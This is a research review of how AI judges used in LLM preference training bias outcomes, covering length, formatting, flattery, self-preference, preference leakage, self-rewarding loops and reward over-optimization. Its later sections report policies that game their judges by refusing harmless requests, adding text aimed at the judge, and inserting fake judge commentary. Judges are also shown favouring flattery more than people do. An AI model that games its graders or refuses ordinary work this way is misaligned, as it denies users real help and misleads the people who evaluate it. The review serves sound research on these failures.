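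With the remedy, the feature mix barely changed over four rounds. Answers grew from 1,135 characters to 1,187, and agreement with human labels rose from 47% to 73% on harmlessness and from 63% to 81% on honesty. GPT-4o both chose the features to preserve and measured whether they had changed, which probably makes the remedy look better at preventing drift than it is, but it had no part in the length or human-label results. Neither this experiment nor Chen and colleagues' included a loop with human raters. Both papers call the initial preferences human, but GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so the drift shows what repeated rounds do to an AI's preferences but not how fast people's would have drifted.

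### Lists and bold text

A policy can add bold text more easily than it can improve an argument, so formatting is an obvious target for online training. Zhang and colleagues found that Arena voters and GPT-4 both favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and that GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which the voters did not. When the researchers removed just one of these features from an answer, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the original 89.5% of the time for bold text, 87% for emojis and 76% for lists.

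A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs containing lists from a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, and a reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the list won raised that to 71.5%, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, about 500 pairs raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. A judge could therefore pass on a formatting preference through a few hundred labels, too few to change its agreement rate much.

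They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO against four reward models, three with added formatting bias and one without. The starting model already used lists and bold text heavily, and all four trained policies used them even more. This happened even with the reward model trained on the filtered data, so filtering slowed the increase but did not stop it.

People share some of this preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one trait while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and asked three people to judge each pair. Four reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but their choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of pairs, so the majority must have favored the list in most pairs too. In the reward models' training data, annotators had chosen the structured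 answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. As with length, the reward models seem to have strengthened a preference that people already had.

### Biases that survive correction

Developers have known about length bias for years, and they train recent reward models on data curated to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words, and the unpadded correct ones averaged 171. An older reward model favoured the padding. Several newer ones penalised it so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

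Fein and colleagues reduced the error by removing the direction in a reward model's internal activations that tracked length. The same technique also reduced the models' bias against expressed uncertainty. It did not work for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because removing that direction also made the reward models less likely to favour answers that agreed with a user who was right.

Correcting length can also shift the training pressure to other features of the answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a leading reward model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, but it also raised the policy's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and cut its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed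 neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. Hedging is easy to drop because it takes words and reward models tend to score it badly anyway.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections for biases of this kind. None came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it to another trait. Such evidence would have to come from answers written after training, because a correction can look perfect on the dataset used to design it. For example, one published method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter answers.

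### Length-controlled win rates

Growth in length also distorts evaluation, because a judge that prefers long answers will score a policy higher even if it has only become wordier. In *BA-DPO* (2026), for example, the AI judge's scores ranked the variants of an 8-billion-parameter model in exactly the order of their answer length.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the usual correction for length. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a logistic regression predicts the judge's verdict from the prompt, the model being tested and the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's. Setting that difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, which is indirect evidence that GPT-4 rewarded length more than Arena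 voters did.

The length-controlled win rate can still change with answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the length instructions given to a single model, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The correction also does not adjust for formatting, flattery or confidence, and it can remove credit for useful detail if that detail made the answer longer.

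The main weakness of length-controlled win rates for comparing where training ends up is that they don't show how long the answers are. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, SPA and the feature-preserving method had similar length-controlled win rates (14.2% and 15.2%), but SPA's answers were twice as long. Anyone comparing a human-judged loop with an AI-judged one would need to report the average answer length alongside the win rate.

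### Direction or speed

In ordinary chat, GPT-4 and Arena voters both favour longer, more formatted answers, so replacing one with the other would at first mainly change how fast answers drift in that direction. Other judges reverse the drift. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used GLM-5.3-Flash to label short Chinese essays by a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The judge chose the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs on which it was consistent. After DPO on 240 of those pairs, the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75, although the prompt asked for about 300. When the data was restricted to pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 30 characters, the median still fell to 121, apparently because the conversational style that the judge favoured tends to be brief. The study covered one small model and one genre, but it shows that balancing length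 in the labels may not stop length from drifting when the judge also prefers a trait correlated with length.

For some traits, an AI judge adds a preference that people don't have, rather than speeding up the effect of one they do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more flattering of two answers about half the time, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75–85% of the time. On those figures, training with human raters would drift little towards flattery, while training with one of those judges would drift towards it steadily.

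Even for length, human raters and an AI judge may not keep pushing answers in the same direction, because people presumably like longer answers only up to a point. Suppose the human raters' reward peaks at 300 words and is 0.2 lower at 100 words from the peak and 0.8 lower at 200. If an AI judge gives the same reward plus 0.002 per word, its reward peaks at 350 words. When the policy starts at 200 words, re-anchored training lengthens its answers under either rater, slightly faster under the AI judge. When it starts at 325 words, training shortens its answers under human raters and lengthens them under the AI judge.

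## Self-preference and models that judge themselves

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or answers like them, more than their quality justifies. Unlike the preferences for length, formatting or flattery that many judges share, it depends on which model is judging. If it affects training, replacing one AI judge with another changes where training ends up, even if both judges agree with people equally often. Human raters have no obvious equivalent, since none of them wrote the answers.

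Most of the difficulty in measuring self-preference comes from accounting for answer quality. A strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's is usually right, so counting how often a judge picks its own answers measures both skill and bias.

### Separating bias from quality

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models. The better a model was at a task, the more often it chose its own answers, and most of those choices were right. In mathematics, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But in the few cases where its own answer was wrong, it still picked it 86% of the time.

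That 86% could reflect incompetence as well as self-preference, because a model that misunderstands a problem will probably misjudge anybody's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. Wherever the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge voted for its own answer. Over 37,448 comparisons, this excess was 10.4% of what earlier methods had measured. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, voted for its own wrong mathematics answers 54% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, though on only 20 problems. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior news summaries less often than for other models' inferior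 ones.

The control also helps with a disagreement about model size. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the rate at which a judge picks its own answers and subtracted the rate at which a panel of three other models picks them. The gap was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version, which suggests that larger models are fairer. But the 0.5B model's answers were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B, which were presumably far better. A judge choosing at random would pick the 0.5B model's answers half the time, and that alone would produce a gap of about this size. With the control of Roytburg and colleagues, the 0.5B model's self-preference on the same kind of prompts fell from 49.8% to −0.2%. The self-preference that remains after the control can increase with size. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, it rose from 2.8 points for the 3B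 version of Qwen 2.5 to 19.3 for the 72B version.

Newer models differ even in the direction of the bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. A judge's pick of its own answer counted only if it made the same pick with the answers in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43% for picking a given outside model's answer over another's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight of the 20 models clearly favoured their own answers, and nine clearly favoured other models'.

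Some of this spread may be ordinary taste. The baseline mostly reflects how often a judge gives the same verdict in both orders, and it doesn't show whether other judges also rate LongCat's answers highly. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with one another and found an equally wide range. On a set of hard prompts, GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did on average, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher.

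Attempts to reduce the bias have had mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning did not help consistently once they applied their control, and that it often made Qwen models worse. Yang and colleagues had judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the models with a strong bias.

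### Recognition, familiarity and labels

Researchers do not agree on what causes self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, review two possible explanations. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models better at recognising their own text also favour it more. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) attribute the bias to familiarity, because judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words the judge can easily predict. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) goes further than this second explanation and describes judges as effectively equating quality with likelihood.

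Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the test by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. Each model then rated all the selections on seven-point scales, with their sources hidden. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers corrected for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and excluded two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

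Labels did affect scores. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt labeled it as the judge's own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of who made it. The effect also appeared when the judges rated research proposals, where it was about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Chae and colleagues take the result without labels as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each model had recognisable habits of selection. But it is weak evidence about prose, because all the selections used the same pre-written sentences and no judge saw wording closer to its own. In an experiment with real answers, Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, and the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The drop fits a style-based explanation, but the rewriting may also have narrowed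 the gap in quality, which would shrink the coin-flip effect too.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers, then had the three original models, the teachers, judge these students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6%. If their two students were evenly matched, that would mean each teacher gave its own student about 62% of the wins, while the other teacher gave that student about 38%.

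GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage towards their respective students. Leakage was also weaker when the judges were more distantly related to the teachers. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the teachers as judges, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

A judge can respond to traces of its own style in its students' answers without recognising whose answers they are. When asked directly to identify their students' answers, the judges were right 30–53% of the time, no better than guessing, although a small classifier trained for the task correctly picked the writer from the three students 82% of the time. In a later run with a newer Gemini as judge, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

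### The pull toward the judge's writing

In an online loop, the policy writes both answers, so the judge wrote both if it is the policy and neither if it is a different model. Either way, it can't favor one answer for being its own. Labeling both as the judge's own would raise both scores, and equal increases wouldn't change which one wins. But two samples from one policy still differ in style and wording, so self-preference can lead the judge to favor the one that reads more like something it would write.

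Suppose the judge's reward is the human reward plus $\lambda \log p_J(y \mid x)$. Here $p_J(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge would itself write answer $y$ to the prompt, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the bias. Since $\exp(\lambda \log p_J/\beta)$ is $p_J^{\lambda/\beta}$, the end-point formula gives

$$\pi^*_J(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^*_H(y \mid x)\; p_J(y \mid x)^{\lambda/\beta}$$

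Training multiplies the human-feedback end point by the judge's own distribution, raised to a power.

Suppose people like two answers equally and the starting policy writes them equally often, but the judge would write the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the judge picks the first in 50.7% of comparisons, a bias that almost no agreement test would detect. At $\beta = 0.1$ the power is 0.2, so the judge's odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{0.2} = 1.32$ to 1, and the policy writes the first answer 57% of the time. With re-anchoring, the power grows by 0.2 each round. After five rounds the policy writes the two answers in the judge's proportions, 80 to 20. After ten it has overshot to 94 to 6, and if the rounds continue it will write only the first answer.

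The formula is an idealisation, and applying $\lambda = 0.02$ to whole answers would be a mistake. Two long answers can easily differ by 50 in log-probability, which would change the reward by a full point and multiply the odds at the end point by about 22,000. Total log-probability also falls with every added word, so the formula taken literally favours short answers, while many judges favour long ones. A bias based on the average log-probability per word, which is closer to perplexity, avoids this. For answers of $L$ words, the power is then $\lambda/(\beta L)$.

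Using human labels does not completely remove the risk of self-preference. The reward model trained on those labels is usually a language model too, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models can be biased toward the styles of particular models.

No study appears to have tracked whether a policy's answers as a whole become more like its judge's writing during an online loop. Li, Sun and colleagues came closest to testing one round. In a variant of their experiment, a student model trained on human-written answers wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini only picked the better one for DPO. Leakage was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the teacher's text. Even the 5.2% may not reflect resemblance, because a policy trained on a judge's picks should score higher with that judge even if it doesn't write like the judge. One round of labels therefore seems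 to transfer much less of a judge's style than imitating its answers does, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen over ten rounds.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a single trait, fondness for a particular animal, such as elephants. The judge is the student's own base model with this fondness added, and it scores lists of invented words or numbers that the student writes. After 80 updates, the experimenters measure how far the student's preferences among animals have shifted, compared with a student whose judge liked a different animal. The paper reports that the judge's scores do pass on traits, although the lists have no obvious connection to animals. If the same is true of writing style, filtering obvious signs of the judge's style out of the training data may not remove its influence.

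Policies do not always learn a judge's other biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added biases to a judge one at a time. The policy learned a bias toward particular words and one toward self-praise on both datasets tested, but it did not learn a bias about tone on one dataset or a bias about format on the other.

A direct measurement would be simple for a judge with public weights. At each checkpoint, experimenters could compute the average log-probability per word that the judge assigns to the policy's answers, and do the same for a policy trained from the same starting model on human labels. They would need the second policy for comparison because training can make any policy's answers more predictable, whether the judge is a human or a model.

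### When the judge is a copy of the policy

Some developers use the starting model itself as the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), for example, includes a baseline in which a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B judges the answers of a policy that started as the same model. In that case $p_J$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the formula becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_H(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

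The self-preference term only sharpens the policy, making common answers more common and rare ones rarer. With $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.1$, if the starting model writes one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%, training raises the first to 62%.

Re-anchoring makes the sharpening build up, and it builds up faster if the latest policy does the judging. With a frozen judge, the power after $t$ rounds is $1 + t\lambda/\beta$. With a live one, each round sharpens a distribution that is already sharper, so the power is $(1+\lambda/\beta)^t$. The share of the 60% answer then grows as follows:

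| Re-anchored rounds | Judge is a frozen copy of the starting model | Judge is the latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 66% | 67% |
| 5 | 69% | 73% |
| 10 | 77% | 92% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% |

A live judge also amplifies chance differences between answers. If one answer gets ahead in an early round through sampling luck, it becomes more familiar to the next judge, which then favours it more.

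A fixed reference policy limits this. If the current policy judges itself but the penalty is still measured against the starting model, the power settles at $1/(1-\lambda/\beta)$, as long as $\lambda$ is smaller than $\beta$. In the example, the power is 1.25 and the answer's share stops at just over 62%. If $\lambda$ reaches $\beta$, the penalty is too weak to keep the policy from collapsing onto one answer.

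Sharpening improves a policy if its most common answer is also its best, and otherwise entrenches its mistake. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes the second case in reasoning tasks, where models that reward their own answers based on confidence give too much reward to confident mistakes. The paper's remedy, which combines rewards from several different models, improved results by 6.2% over the best self-rewarding method and came within 3.6% of training with verified answers.

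### Training a model on its own verdicts

Besides preferring familiar text, a real self-judge assesses each answer against instructions. It may therefore recognise a good answer that it seldom writes, as the same-checkpoint experiment of Lee and colleagues suggested. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) based a training method on this possibility in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

They started from Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers, along with 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of five. The model itself had written the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers as people had. This produced the first model. Each later round then went as follows:

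1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times, and the grades are averaged.
4. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO on these pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$, produces the next model.

The second model learned from 3,964 such pairs and the third from 6,942. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers checked how often each model ranked two answers in the same order as people:

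| Model | Win rate over GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (no self-judging yet) | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Second | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Third | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

In direct comparisons, the third model beat the second 47.7% of the time, lost 12.5% of the time, and tied otherwise. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model had written which answer, and later models did better there too.

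It is unclear how much of the gain came from length. The third model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the first's, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped it. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, which they interpret as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. Several scores on standard tests fell between the first model and the third, for example from 60.3 to 57.7 on school mathematics problems.

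Human-ranked data accounts for most of the improvement in judging. Agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1%, for a model trained without the grading examples, to 81.7%, and two rounds of self-training contributed three points of that rise. The test also used answers that people had written, so it can't show whether the third model was a good judge of its own much longer answers, as the next round would have required.

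People still influenced the loop by writing the grading instructions. Agreement with human rankings was 65.1% with the chosen instructions and 26.6% with an alternative version. The chosen version gives its fourth point to an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so a policy trained on those grades would move toward the usual style of AI assistants even if the judge had no self-preference.

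*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses two weaknesses of this method: answers grow longer, and the judge gets no direct training. The starting model is Llama 3 8B Instruct, first trained on the same kind of grading examples. In each of four rounds, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and grades every answer 11 times. To control length, the paper takes the shortest answer with nearly the top score as the winner and the longest with nearly the bottom score as the loser.

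In the first two rounds the model also plays a third role, the meta-judge. For each prompt, it compares pairs of written judgments of the answer whose grades varied most. The researchers convert these comparisons into ratings and use the best and worst judgments as another preference pair for DPO, so the model's own comparisons train it as a judge.

Length-controlled win rates over GPT-4 Turbo rose in every round, both with the meta-judge and in a comparison run that had only the length control:

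| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Average characters | Meta-rewarding | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1,983 | 27.9% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 1,940 | 32.7% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 1,967 | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 2,005 | 39.4% | 2,003 |

Before the first round, the model scored 25.5% and its answers averaged 1,943 characters. Length barely changed over four rounds in either run, so a self-judging loop doesn't have to produce ever longer answers. Without the length control, the fourth round alone would have lengthened the meta-rewarding model's answers from 2,064 characters to 2,212.

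Using an outside judge to choose the first-round pairs lowered the win rate from 27.9% with self-judging to 24.6%, even though the judge, Starling-RM-34B, was a reward model four times the size of the policy. The paper suggests that the reward model's bias toward longer answers may be responsible. No run in either paper used human labels on the policy's new answers, so neither paper can show how much the end point of self-judged training differs from that of human-judged training.

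The meta-judge preferred whichever judgment gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. Training on those choices made the judge's grades more generous, and its average for the same set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five. The meta-judge's bias toward the judgment that came first also grew. The last two rounds did not use the meta-judge.

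The grades bunched near the top as they rose, because no grade can exceed five. A uniform rise would not have affected training. The judge partly offset the bunching by using grades such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was told to use whole numbers. When most answers score almost the same, small random differences between grades have more influence over which answer counts as best and which as worst, and the policy learns from those choices in the next round.

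## What happens when training continues past the judge's reliability

A judge's scores can rise because the policy's answers are improving or because the policy is learning to write answers that the judge overrates. Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising the score while quality by an independent standard falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Detecting it requires an evaluator that plays no part in training. Human raters could fill this role, but tracking quality through a whole run takes so many labels that researchers often use another AI model.

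### The rise and the fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements and used no human labels. In place of people, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The study then trained a policy against each smaller model and used the gold model only to evaluate the policy's answers. As training continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

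With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls back to its starting level at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so their peaks were higher and came later. If $a/b$ goes from 2 to 3, the peak moves from a distance of 2.7 to 7.4. Making the policy five times larger barely moved the peak.

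The KL penalty did not help much. It had about the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on training settings. A penalty of the right strength would stop the policy near the peak gold score, but choosing that strength requires knowing where the peak is.

Random error in the reward model's scores would not normally cause such a fall. Suppose the reward model's score is $s = r + z$, where $r$ is the true reward and $z$ is independent noise, both bell-shaped with an average of zero. Then the expected true reward of an answer with score $s$ is

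$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(z)}\; s$$

If the noise in a reward model's score varies as much as true quality does, quality rises half as fast as the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think that when quality does fall, the main cause is answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better across all the lengths in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

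Collecting fresh labels and refitting the reward model during training should delay the fall in the gold score. If the curve keeps the same constants after each refit, splitting a run into $k$ equal stages raises the final gold score by $b\,d \log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages.

They also point out a second source of over-optimization, which their experiment leaves out. The labels can differ from what people want, just as the reward model can differ from the labels. Using a live AI judge avoids the reward model's errors but not the judge's own disagreements with people. Switching to DPO does not avoid the problem either, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work found the same rise and fall in direct optimization, which uses no reward model.

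### Human and AI labels side by side

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared training on human labels with training on simulated ones. The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and collected preferences between its answers to about 10,000 instructions. One set of labels came from crowdworkers. Another came from a pool of 13 AI annotators, built from three OpenAI models with varying prompts. The researchers flipped a quarter of this pool's verdicts at random to imitate human inconsistency. A third set came from GPT-4 with a single prompt and no random sampling. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, then optimized against it with increasing strength.

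| Source of the labels | Variance | Evaluator | Win rate as optimization continued | Win rate of one trained policy, with human evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | People | Rose, then fell | 55% |
| 13 AI annotators, a quarter of verdicts flipped | 0.43 | The same pool without the flips | Rose, then fell | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.1 | The same GPT-4 prompt | Did not fall | 50% |

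The variance is how often a single label differs from the majority of three others from the same source. All the win rates are against an older OpenAI model, which the starting policy beat 44% of the time according to human raters.

The third row does not show that a consistent AI judge is safe to train against for longer. In every row, the source of the labels also did the evaluating, so the curves can show only one kind of error, the reward model's failure to match its labels. GPT-4's verdicts are consistent and therefore easy to learn, which leaves little of that error to exploit. But if GPT-4 had a preference that people lack, both training and evaluation would reward it, and the policy could move toward it indefinitely without its win rate falling.

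Human evaluators put the GPT-4-trained policy six points above the starting model and five points below the human-trained one. The five-point gap is about twice its standard error, and the runs did not all use the same KL penalty, so the gap is only moderate evidence that human labels were better. More importantly, people judged only one checkpoint of the GPT-4-trained policy, so it is unknown whether their approval would have peaked and then fallen while GPT-4's stayed high. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for each human evaluation of a model, so evaluating ten checkpoints would have cost only about $2,400.

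Other comparisons of human and AI evaluators also can't show whether their verdicts diverge as training continues. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, for example, found that AI judges and people differed over ties, but it covered only one trained policy and used non-expert raters.

Most of the decline in the simulated runs came from the random flips. Without them, the 13 annotators produced no decline, despite their different models and prompts. Flipping 25% of verdicts caused a decline, but flipping 17.5% did not. In theory, with unlimited labels, random flips shrink the gaps between rewards but don't change the ranking. With 10,000 pairs, chance errors don't fully average out, and the reward model learns some of them. Once frozen, it repeats those mistakes whenever the policy writes a similar answer. Noisy raters can therefore leave a reward model with consistent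 biases, which is probably why the human-labelled run declined.

If that is right, replacing people with a consistent AI judge removes one cause of over-optimization, because its labels produce a reward model that matches the labeler's preferences more closely. It also adds another cause, because the judge's preferences differ from people's. For one of the best GPT-4 prompts, the majority verdict differed from the human majority on 33% of pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human votes, since each human majority came from only four of them.

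### When the AI standard fails too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) most clearly shows the danger of using an AI as the independent standard. The study followed the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. The standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores and then served as judges in training three policies, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 8B.

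Policies trained with judges that gave a score immediately showed the familiar pattern. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither a 14-billion-parameter judge nor any of four KL penalties, from 0.001 to 0.1, prevented it.

Other judges reasoned in writing before scoring. If they had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, the policies trained with them kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's standard. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, using a measure on which 1 is perfect:

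| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's score for the policies, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | Falls |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.86 | Falls |
| 4B, reasons in imitation of gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, reasons in imitation of gpt-oss-120b | 0.89 | High |

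A judge's agreement does not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement led to a fall, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement did not. The length of a judge's reasoning also mattered. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring was exploited more severely than one that wrote about 200, and neither did as well as judges that wrote nearly 1,000.

Liu and colleagues then read about a hundred answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found them useless. The policy refused ordinary, harmless requests and added text that led both its training judge and gpt-oss-120b to rate the refusals as correct. Its score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so a developer who checked the answers at step 500 might have seen nothing unusual.

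The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that differs from the training setup in its prompts, its judge (GPT-4.1) and its use of pairwise comparison. In creative writing it scored 89.6%, above Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult technical prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. It also relied on text aimed at the judge. The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already warned of answers crafted to earn a high score, and more specific warnings did not fix the problem. The two policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

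One likely explanation is that a judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b also acquired its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge could also exploit gpt-oss-120b. If so, making a training judge more like the evaluator can make over-optimization harder to detect without making it less likely.

The experiment had no human raters apart from the researchers reading outputs. Raters weren't needed to show that a refusal is a poor answer to a request for an essay. But without them, we don't know how people would have ranked the less extreme policies from earlier in training, or whether their ratings would have peaked at the same point as gpt-oss-120b's. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and stronger judges may be harder to fool in this way.

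### Problems with known answers

Mathematics problems need no second judge, because a program can compare the policy's final answer with the correct one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style problems. A weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether its answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, without a separate reward model.

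The policy's accuracy on unseen problems rose to about 73%, then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. The same policy reached 77% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, so the policy surpassed the judge before the judge's errors began to lower its accuracy.

As the reward rose, the policy increasingly tailored its solutions to the judge. It began inserting commentary written as if by the judge or an opposing debater, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Persuasion also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, possibly because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems.

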